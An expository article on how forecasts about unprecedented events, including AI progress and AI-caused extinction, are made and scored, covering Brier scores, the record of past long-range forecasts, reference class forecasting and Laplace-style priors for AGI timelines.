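# Forecasting without a track record: how claims about future AI and other unprecedented events are made and judged

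## Forecasts, track records and questions that have none

Forecasting is the practice of stating in advance what will happen and how likely it is. Weather services, central banks, insurers and intelligence agencies all do it, and people learn how far to trust them by recording how their forecasts compare with what happened. A forecasting question is settled once its answer is known. A track record is a body of past forecasts, by one person or one method, on settled questions of a similar kind. Some questions about the future have no track record because the event has never happened, is decades away, or would leave nobody to check the forecast. Many questions about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) are like this, but researchers still assign probabilities to them.

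It is useful to compare two such questions, whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem and whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The first now has an answer. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, by one of the company's internal systems, that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result the same day. In November Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann Hypothesis, about the distribution of the prime numbers. He released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and a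 day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

### Forecast, projection, scenario, argument

A forecast is a claim that a stated event will happen by a stated date, usually with a probability attached. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts, and the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

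A projection works out what follows if some assumption holds. "If scores on hard mathematics tests keep rising at last year's rate, AI will reach the level of these problems in 2031" is an invented example. It can be sound even if the rise stops next month, because whoever made it never claimed the rise would continue. For the IPCC (2018), the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, a prediction is an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve, while a projection depends on an assumed path of emissions. According to the IPCC Data Distribution Centre's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast when someone brands it "most likely".

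A scenario is a connected account of how events could unfold, with or without a probability. In a scenario for the mathematical example, a company might train a system on computer-checked proofs, the system might find a flaw in the fluid equations that no person had suspected, and mathematicians might then spend years working out why the proof works. The IPCC Data Distribution Centre asks that a scenario be coherent and plausible, and says that it is not a forecast.

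An argument gives premises for a conclusion and may not include a date or a number. In 2020, one could have argued that a computer can check a proof automatically, that AI systems improve fastest where checking is automatic, and that AI would therefore eventually outdo people at proving theorems. A critic can attack a premise of that argument or the step to its conclusion, whereas a critic of the 60% forecast has to say what the number should have been. Much confusion about AI comes from readers who mistake forecasts, scenarios and arguments for one another, for instance by counting a scenario as a failed forecast because part of it did not come true.

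### Scoring a forecast

Only forecasts have a standard numerical score. Meteorologists needed one first. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that the checking of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because nobody could agree on a scale of goodness. The scale that now carries his name is simple, and the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines it as an average of squared errors, which written out in full is:

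$$B = \frac{(f_1 - o_1)^2 + (f_2 - o_2)^2 + \cdots + (f_N - o_N)^2}{N}$$

Here $B$ is the Brier score, $f_1$ is the stated probability for the first question, $o_1$ is 1 if that event happened and 0 if it did not, and so on through all $N$ questions. A forecast of 80% scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

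The squaring matters because it rewards honest forecasts. If an event's probability is $p$ and the forecaster states $f$, the expected score is $p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2$, which simplifies to $(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when $f = p$, so a forecaster who wants a good score should state exactly what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

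Calibration measures only how well stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still useless. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that reviewed the record of long-range forecasting, points out that anyone can look well calibrated by giving 50% to heads on every toss of a fair coin. Suppose that 50 out of 100 events happen. One forecaster gives every event 50%. Another gives 90% to 50 of them, of which 45 happen, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second a better score of 0.09, because the second can tell likely events from unlikely ones, an ability forecasters call resolution or discrimination. Scores also depend on how hard the questions were, so a sports forecaster may outscore a forecaster of rare disasters just by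 picking an easier subject.

### What happens with small probabilities

The Brier score works well for daily rain forecasts but badly for a single rare event. Suppose one person gives an event a 0.4% chance, another gives it 3%, and it does not happen. They score 0.000016 and 0.0009. The lower forecast scores better by less than a thousandth of a point, and it would have done so even if 3% had been the true probability. An observer who began undecided between the two forecasts should now favour the lower one by only 50.7% to 49.3%.

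More questions help to distinguish the two forecasts, but slowly. Across 100 comparable and independent questions, a 0.4% forecast implies about 0.4 events and a 3% forecast implies about 3. The chance of seeing no events is 67% under the lower forecast and 5% under the higher one, so seeing none would favour the lower forecast by about 14 to 1. A single event would reduce those odds to less than 2 to 1.

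A real example comes from the public forecasting site Metaculus, where *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, asked about the period before July 2025. The 73 forecasters gave a median probability of 1% and a mean of 2.8%. No AI system solved one in that period, so the two forecasts score 0.0001 and 0.0008. Fourteen months later, one did. Nobody can tell from these scores whether 1% was too low to begin with.

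Even waiting for a rare event to happen may barely separate good forecasters from bad ones. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or other great catastrophe, so that one comes after fifty years on average. If it arrives in year fifty, a person who says 0% every year has a perfect record for the first 49 years, and a person who correctly says 2% has a slightly worse one. Their total scores after year fifty are 1.00 and 0.98, where lower is better, so the more accurate forecaster moves ahead only in the last year, and by only 0.02.

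When an event does happen, though, it can count heavily against a forecaster who gave it almost no chance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance to a proof within a 40-day window and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Someone who had said 5% would have given the outcome a hundred times the probability that Claude did.

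### Chance and ignorance

The calculation with 100 questions assumed that they were independent, which is a strong assumption for questions about AI. It helps to separate two sources of uncertainty. One is chance variation, as in rolls of a fair die, where knowing more about the die does not help but the results average out over many rolls. The other is lack of knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Before November 2026 nobody knew whether the Riemann Hypothesis was true, but its truth was not random, and a mathematician who gave it a 95% probability was describing the state of the evidence.

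Both kinds can produce the same probability. If half the coins in a box have two heads and half have two tails, a coin drawn without looking has a 50% chance of landing heads on its first toss, just as a fair coin does. Over a hundred tosses, however, the fair coin gives roughly fifty heads, while the coin from the box gives either a hundred or none. Forecasting each of the box coin's hundred tosses before the first one therefore amounts to making the same guess a hundred times.

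The answers to different questions about AI often depend on the same thing, such as how quickly the systems improve. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes dozens of open mathematical problems that were solved within a few months of 2026, either by AI systems or by people who relied heavily on them. A forecaster who had given each problem a 1% chance of being solved in that time would have been wrong dozens of times because of a single mistake about how good the systems were about to become. A long list of settled AI questions may therefore provide much less evidence than its length suggests.

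### Why the record is missing

Time is the most obvious obstacle. A forecast's horizon is the gap between when it is made and the date it is about, and Sempere notes that long horizons leave few chances to predict, check and improve. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve early if it happens, but otherwise stays open until the deadline. The expert panel's first results on the Millennium problems came out in November 2025, with dates as far off as 2040, and the first AI proof arrived ten months later. But a question about extinction by 2100 can't resolve "no" for more than seventy years, which is longer than most careers.

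Waiting does not help when a question has no earlier cases. Forecasters like to start from a base rate, which is how often an event occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Dan Mayland is a superforecaster, someone picked for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that settled within about a year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he describes trying to find a base rate for the Millennium problems in mathematics. People had solved one of the seven problems since 2000, but Mayland would not treat that as a rate of one in 25 years, because the problems were on average about a century old. No AI had solved any of them. He still had related evidence, such as results on competition problems and research-level tests. Human extinction has no past cases,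 and it is much less clear what would count as related evidence.

Vague wording can make even a question with a near date hard to judge. Open Philanthropy cites a 1964 forecast that predicted "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Careful drafting fixes this but can delay the answer, as the Millennium question shows. In the expert panel's version, "solved" means accepted by the Clay Mathematics Institute. The institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance among mathematicians before the institute will consider a proposed solution. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the institute welcomed the formally verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and said that its evaluation would remain unhurried.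 Neither of the 2026 proofs can meet the two-year condition before late 2028.

So the part of the panel's question that asks about 2027 will probably resolve "no", although AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Mayland, who had read the rules and forecast 2%, would then score 0.0004. A panelist who foresaw the events of 2026 exactly but skipped the rules and said 90% would score 0.81. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has different rules, which require the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge's proof may never count for that question, because he describes steering Claude towards the right setting.

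"Human extinction" is clearer than most terms in this area, but "causes" is ambiguous. If a person uses an AI system to design a pathogen, it is unclear whether AI caused what follows. The wider phrase "existential risk" is even less clear because, as Sempere observes, it can mean extinction or the loss of much of humanity's potential, and there is no agreed measure of potential.

A track record can also become outdated. In July 2026 the Metaculus forecast for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was in the 2040s, and just before the announcement it was about 2035. Mowshowitz grants that many users do not update their forecasts, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. A century of experience with how slowly mathematicians solve great problems had become a poor guide within months. Sempere worries more generally that good short-run forecasters may have habits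 suited to slow technological change. Predicting that "things will change more slowly than you think" works for most short-run questions. Forecasting extinction by 2100 is harder still, since the AI systems and institutions that matter most may not exist yet.

Some forecasts change the outcome they predict. A forecast that AI will probably prove a conjecture might attract money and talent and bring the proof forward, but it could not make a false conjecture true. The effect could be large for forecasts of extinction. If a forecast of high risk leads governments to act and the danger passes, the forecast will look wrong because people believed it. One can instead ask for a conditional forecast, the probability of extinction if nobody takes precautions, but as Sempere says, nobody can resolve that question once somebody has taken them.

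The last obstacle applies only to the second example. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be there to score the forecast, so only survival can ever be scored, however the question is worded and however long we wait. The Brier score then no longer rewards honest forecasts. If humanity survives, a forecast $f$ scores $f^2$, which is lowest at zero, so a forecaster who wants the best score should say 0% whatever they believe.

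### The claim, the person and the method

Once the outcome of a forecast is known, it is easy to conclude too much from it, because there are three different things to judge: the claim, the forecaster and the method. Judging the claim means asking whether, for example, 20% was a reasonable probability given what people knew. Judging the forecaster means asking whether they do well in general. Judging the method means asking whether it tends to produce good forecasts, whoever uses it.

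Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, against medians of 20.4% for the panel's experts and 20.5% for its superforecasters. If Clay accepts one of the proofs by then, he will score 0.36 and the medians about 0.63 (lower is better). That would be a good result for his claim but weak evidence of his skill, because it is only one question and an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that the biggest influence on his number was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Later press coverage suggested Navier–Stokes. The timing and the problem were both nearly right, though the result came from a rival company. To judge whether forecasters should listen to the heads of AI companies, one would need to know those heads' other predictions,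 including the forgotten ones, and how well forecasters did who ignored them. Open Philanthropy found that very few studies of forecasting were designed to show which factors had made the accurate forecasts accurate.

There is no outcome against which to judge a claim about extinction by 2100, the person who made it or the method behind it. People can examine the reasons for the claim, or look at how the person or method did on other questions and argue about whether those questions are similar enough. Forecasters chosen for their good records can still disagree. Sempere reports that his own forecasting group, Samotsvety, expected relatively large changes from AI, while the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute picked for its survey of existential risks expected less.

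## How past long-range forecasts turned out

Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored yet, but people have long made forecasts ten or more years ahead, and the target dates of many have passed. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reviewed past long-range forecasting exercises to find out how accurate they tend to be, and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them.

### Why most old forecasts teach so little

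Many old forecasts are too vague to score, such as one about "reliable weather forecasts". A 1964 forecast was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether that would include a machine that did well only on IQ tests, or one that beat people at chess. Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The two sources researchers later found for the actual figure disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

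Most of the old exercises either gave no confidence levels or used words like "likely" that people read in very different ways, so nobody can check their calibration. Muehlhauser also rarely found a baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the same year or a straight-line extension of the trend, that would help show how difficult the questions were.

Muehlhauser doubts that the forecasters had much reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises went back to check the forecasts. Some studies that did plan a check used scoring rules that failed to reward honest probabilities. Few of the studies were randomised trials, and the rest can't show whether good results came from the method or the forecasters. Muehlhauser wanted to know about the forecasts that grantmakers make, often quickly and sometimes about unprecedented events. It was unclear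 how far results on other kinds of question would apply to these.

Open Philanthropy paid for a new study by Mullins, of the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. The study treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year, which led to some strange verdicts, and Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from it. He thought the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest to what he was looking for.

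### Political forecasts checked after 25 years

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. Each question had a fixed set of answers, so he knew how well random guessing would do. It would be right a third of the time, for example, on whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* quotes a later summary, co-written by Tetlock, in which the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Experts who applied one big idea to everything did worse than chance, while those who drew on many ideas did better than chance.

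Most of the "long-term" forecasts in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* covered only three to five years, and few of the ten-year ones had come due when he wrote it. The book therefore doesn't prove that nobody can forecast more than five years ahead, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

The longer forecasts could not be scored until 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored two sets of them, one from 13 forecasters in 1988 and the other from 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would declare itself a nuclear power, and back the claim with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. They spent about a minute on each country. The table gives their Brier scores, where lower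 is better.

| Topic and horizon | Share that happened | Always say 0% | Always say the true share | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
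| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Always forecasting the true share of events that happened is a demanding baseline, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known that share. The nuclear specialists still beat it at 25 years, with a score half as large. Specialists in border disputes did no better than other forecasters, although both groups beat the baseline.

In a follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), the same researchers measured how well the forecasters told events from non-events. The score is the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Specialists scored 0.98 on nuclear weapons at five years and 0.97 at 25, while the score on borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The commentary credits the political scientist Daniel Treisman with the plausible explanation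 that a country needs a few identifiable things to build a bomb, such as the technology and leaders who want one, whereas borders change for many different local reasons.

But the nuclear result rests on very few events. Only India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, in 2006, counted as new nuclear powers. They produce five events at the 25-year horizon because both groups forecast Pakistan and North Korea. Iran could easily have been another. Specialists gave it a 52% chance on average, against 71% for Pakistan. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb, the specialists' lead grew slightly. When they also added Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, the lead shrank but did not disappear.

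The researchers had also picked questions that forecasters had a reasonable chance of answering well. Both topics change slowly, and the questions covered countries where change was at least imaginable. The researchers acknowledge that sceptics can attribute the success to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The study therefore shows that forecasting 25 years ahead is not always hopeless, but it provides little evidence of how often it works.

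It also found that most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods, a mistake that matters more as the horizon grows. If a risk stays constant, a 10% chance over five years implies a chance of $1-(1-0.1)^5$, or 41%, over 25 years. The nuclear specialists came closest to this formula.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Technology forecasts also did much better in some fields than in others. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade. About 45%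 of the forecasts met that standard. The share was about 80% in computing and communications, and 50% or less in every other field. Cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business did best, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

Whether 45% is a good result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates, which might mean they expected that share to come true. Muehlhauser (2017) supports this reading with a second list from the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so their probability for each item on the "very likely" list should have been above 83%. Giving all hundred items exactly 83%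 would produce a Brier score of about 0.39, much worse than the 0.25 from giving them all 50%.

Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), agrees that past forecasters were overconfident but is more impressed by the 45% success rate. He thinks people can often get 40–50% of interesting predictions right even when they are bad at judging how confident to be. He may be right, but nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same hundred innovations, so we can't tell how interesting these predictions were.

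Since 1971, Japan's government has run a larger exercise, asking experts every few years when they expect hundreds of technologies to arrive. It uses the Delphi method, in which participants revise their answers after seeing the group's. About twenty years after the first survey, roughly two-thirds of the developments it covered had happened at least in part, but fewer than a third had happened in full. How accurate the survey appears therefore depends heavily on how much credit partial successes get.

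### How grading changes the record

The same problem explains much of a disagreement between Karnofsky and Dan Luu, a software engineer. Karnofsky wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict technology, without picking people famous for being right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, and had the consultancy Arb Research collect predictions from about a third of their non-fiction. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the author's average time horizon. The table covers predictions that looked 30 or more years ahead, and its last column counts near misses and ambiguous cases as wrong.

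| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without ambiguous cases and near misses | Hit rate if they count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky calls Asimov's forecasting record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. Asimov's hits include a 1964 prediction that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read books, but he also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

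Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and marked their predictions strictly as written. Many predictions were too vague or too far in the future to score. The three futurists with enough scorable predictions got 3%, 7% and 10% right. The 7% score was for Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting ever-faster technological progress, who has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right.

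Strict marking explains part of the gap. Luu would throw out some of the predictions that Arb marked "unambiguously right", including one that said something "may well" happen and one that was a string of questions about computers in sport. Luu would also count near misses as wrong. Luu gives the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for a list of predictions from 2004, but would give him 7 or 8 if being roughly right were enough.

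The score also depends on how graders combine their ratings. Volunteers rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from true to false. Of all the individual ratings, 12% were "true" and 52% "false". Luu prefers to average the ratings for each prediction, which leaves only 3 of the 105 rounding to "true", and presents this as correcting an inflated score. The pooled figures are flawed because volunteers could skip any prediction they liked, but averaging pulls the results towards the middle of the scale. It therefore lowers the share of "false" results too, to 32 predictions, or 30%, on Luu's own count.

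The choice of forecasters probably affects the scores more than any of this. Luu accepts that the science fiction writers would still score well above the futurists after stricter marking. Futurists become famous for bold predictions. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil expected that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. At the other extreme, the economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, largely by betting against other people's wild claims. We can't use either the 7% or Caplan's 100% to predict how well a careful person would do on a question they didn't choose.

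### Early predictions of AI

Predictions of human-level AI had a poor record for decades. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions going back to 1950. More than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts gave dates similar to those of non-experts, and the predictions that had already failed were similar to those whose dates had not yet passed.

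If people in the 1960s and the 2000s both say "about twenty years", their answers can't reflect how close the technology is. AI could still be close, since someone who says "twenty years" every year will eventually be right. The collected predictions were also not a random sample of opinion, because a person who expects AI in twenty years has more reason to publish a date than one who expects it in three hundred.

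Narrower predictions were easier to judge and sometimes correct. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Since 2022, forecasts of AI progress have more often been narrow in this way.

### What proved predictable

All three science fiction writers were better at foreseeing what technology would be able to do than how it would affect the economy or culture. Arb's pooled counts give a hit rate of 51% for predictions about technological capabilities and 35% for predictions about economic or cultural effects. This fits the impression in *Futurism's Track Record* that futurists judge feasibility fairly well but tend to expect things too soon and can't foresee the social consequences.

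Forecasts based on numbers have also been more accurate than forecasts based on opinion. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested nine features of old forecasts and found that only two, quantitative methods and shorter horizons, were significantly associated with higher accuracy. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* summarises a related Tauri Group review of 2,092 technology forecasts, which also found numerical trends more accurate than opinion.

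But a forecaster still has to know which trends will last. Kay (1998) points out in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone who projected the pace of progress in transport, materials and medicines forward from 1966 would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one large exception. Albright suggests that computing kept its pace because falling costs made further innovation cheaper and let more people contribute to it.

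Some economic quantities are predictable in a weaker sense. Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six statistical models on ten economic variables from many countries. Each model gives a range of outcomes with probabilities attached, and a well-calibrated model's 80% range should contain the true value about 80% of the time. For variables that tend to return to an average, a simple model was reasonably well calibrated at both 10 and 25 years. It can be written as:

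$$y_{t+1} = \mu + \rho\,(y_t - \mu) + \varepsilon$$

Here $y_t$ is this year's value, $\mu$ is the long-run average, $\rho$ is the share of the gap between them that remains after each year, and $\varepsilon$ is a random shock. If $\rho$ is 0.8, only 11% of today's gap is left after ten years and less than half a percent after 25, so the forecast is effectively the historical average with a range around it. For variables that wander without returning to an average, Lunsford and West found that a random walk worked reasonably well. Its forecast is always today's value, and its range grows with the square root of time, so the range at 25 years is five times as wide as at one year.

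These models do well largely because their forecasts express so much uncertainty. Such forecasts are useful to someone planning a pension fund, but they give no warning of a break with the past. Even this modest success may not extend to much longer periods. The 2024 version of the paper also tested forecasts over 50 years and found no model well calibrated.

### Which forecasts survive

Old forecasts can be counted only if somebody kept them. Luu observes that a futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right still has 20 successes to advertise. Few readers will look up the other 480. Forecasters who grade themselves tend to report high scores. Hines, a futurist, put his own and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67%, and described Albright's results as cold water in the face.

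Karnofsky tried to avoid this bias by choosing people who were famous for their stories. But a reader, chris lons, replied that science fiction writers may need to foresee the future reasonably well to stay famous, because stories that came to look ridiculous would have lost their readers. People can also remember bad forecasts if they are funny enough, so the direction of the bias in any particular collection isn't obvious.

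Researchers also narrow the sample when they drop forecasts they can't score. The Tauri Group kept 2,092 that were specific and complete enough to check. Such forecasts are often about things people already measure, which may be easier to predict than a new kind of machine or a change in how people live.

The best protection is to write down every forecast before anyone knows the answers, as Tetlock did. His 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within a hundred years. The nuclear specialists put it at 40% on average and the others at 42%, and the question runs until 2097.

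## Base rates for events that have never happened

A forecaster without a track record can still look up how similar cases turned out. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman saw the value of this on a team writing a high-school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had needed. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

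Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo distinguish the inside view, a forecast built from the details of a case, from the outside view, a forecast based on the outcomes of similar cases. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a method for taking the outside view, called reference class forecasting. A planner picks a class of finished projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to resemble the new project. The planner then works out how widely their outcomes varied and where the new project probably falls among them.

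### Where base rates work

Transport planners had good reason to adjust their forecasts using the record of past projects. In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more, and the forecasts had not improved in 70 years. The promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh estimated its cost at about £320 million, which was a base cost of £255 million plus 25% for risks and optimism. The consultancy Ove Arup instead added 57% to the base cost, enough to have kept 80% of past rail projects within budget, and got £400 million.

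*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found generally positive results. The method improved cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey, for example, but not for a Danish megaproject. One comparison found that it beat other methods only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Planners can narrow the class to more similar projects, but then they have fewer cases to learn from.

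Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so cost estimators have to base their estimates on other projects of similar novelty and complexity. This may give a reasonable cost for a completed plant, but it doesn't give the probability that anyone will complete one. Flyvbjerg accepts that this method, called reference class forecasting, can miss outcomes outside all precedent, and that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies.

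### No successes so far

If an event has never happened, dividing past successes by past attempts gives a probability of zero, however few the attempts. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a better rule. Suppose each attempt, or trial, has the same unknown chance $p$ of success, and that before the first trial every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$, so each failure makes high values of $p$ less believable. Averaging $p$ over what remains gives the chance of success on the next trial:

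$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1/[(n+1)(n+2)]}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

The next trial therefore fails with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$, the one after it with probability $(n+2)/(n+3)$, and so on. When we multiply these together, most of the terms cancel, and the chance of no success in $m$ more trials is:

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}\times\frac{n+2}{n+3}\times\cdots\times\frac{n+m}{n+m+1} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

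*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 the field had gone 70 years without AGI. The rule then gives a 1/72 chance, or 1.4%, of AGI in the next year. The chance of no AGI in the next ten years is 71/81, which leaves a chance of about 12% that it arrives in that time.

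But applied in 1956, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Anyone who knew that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year would have rejected both figures, and Davidson points out that a forecast that starts too optimistic is still too optimistic after it is updated for the failures.

### What counts as a trial

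Under Laplace's rule, counting each month as a trial instead of each year barely changes the probability for the next decade, raising it from 12.3% to 12.5%. Counting each researcher-year as a trial raises it to about 65% if research effort keeps growing at about 11% a year, as the number of peer-reviewed AI papers did over the two decades before Davidson wrote. At that rate, researchers will do nearly twice as much work in the next ten years as in all the years before.

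Davidson prefers to count each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one trial, assuming that each increase brings a similar amount of progress. If research grows at a steady rate, every year then contains the same number of trials, and the estimate returns to about 12%.

Computing power raises the same difficulty. Davidson estimated that the computation used to develop the largest AI system had grown by nearly 18 powers of ten between 1956 and 2020. He expected between three and six more by 2036, depending on whether the most expensive training run by then cost $100 million or $100 billion. With each 1% increase as a trial, Laplace's rule gives 16% or 26% for AGI by 2036. With each single calculation as a trial, it gives more than 99%, because almost all the calculations were still to come. (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than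 $100 million, so the lower spending assumption is out of date.)

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson kept Laplace's way of learning from failure but changed its starting point. His framework has four inputs: when to start counting, what counts as a trial, the chance of success on the first trial, and how quickly failures should lower that chance. He calls the last input the number of "virtual successes", as if the forecaster had seen some successes before the count began. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty trials fail. The estimate drops to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/105 with ten, and 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson found one virtual success the most reasonable.

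With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of $1/N$, the chance of success within $m$ trials, after $n$ failures, is:

$$\frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

Laplace's rule is the case where $N$ is 2. Calendar years in the table are counted from 1956. The third column gives Davidson's forecast, which used data to the end of 2020, and the last column gives the result of the same formula after 70 years.

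| First-trial probability | AGI within the first 100 years | AGI by 2036, as of 2020 | AGI within ten years, as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The first-trial probability matters most. Seventy years without success lower Laplace's estimate for the next year from 1/2 to 1/72, but they lower an estimate that starts at 1/300 only to 1/370. The lack of AGI so far is therefore weak evidence that it will stay out of reach. Someone who gives it a very low chance must be relying mostly on a prior belief that it would probably take centuries.

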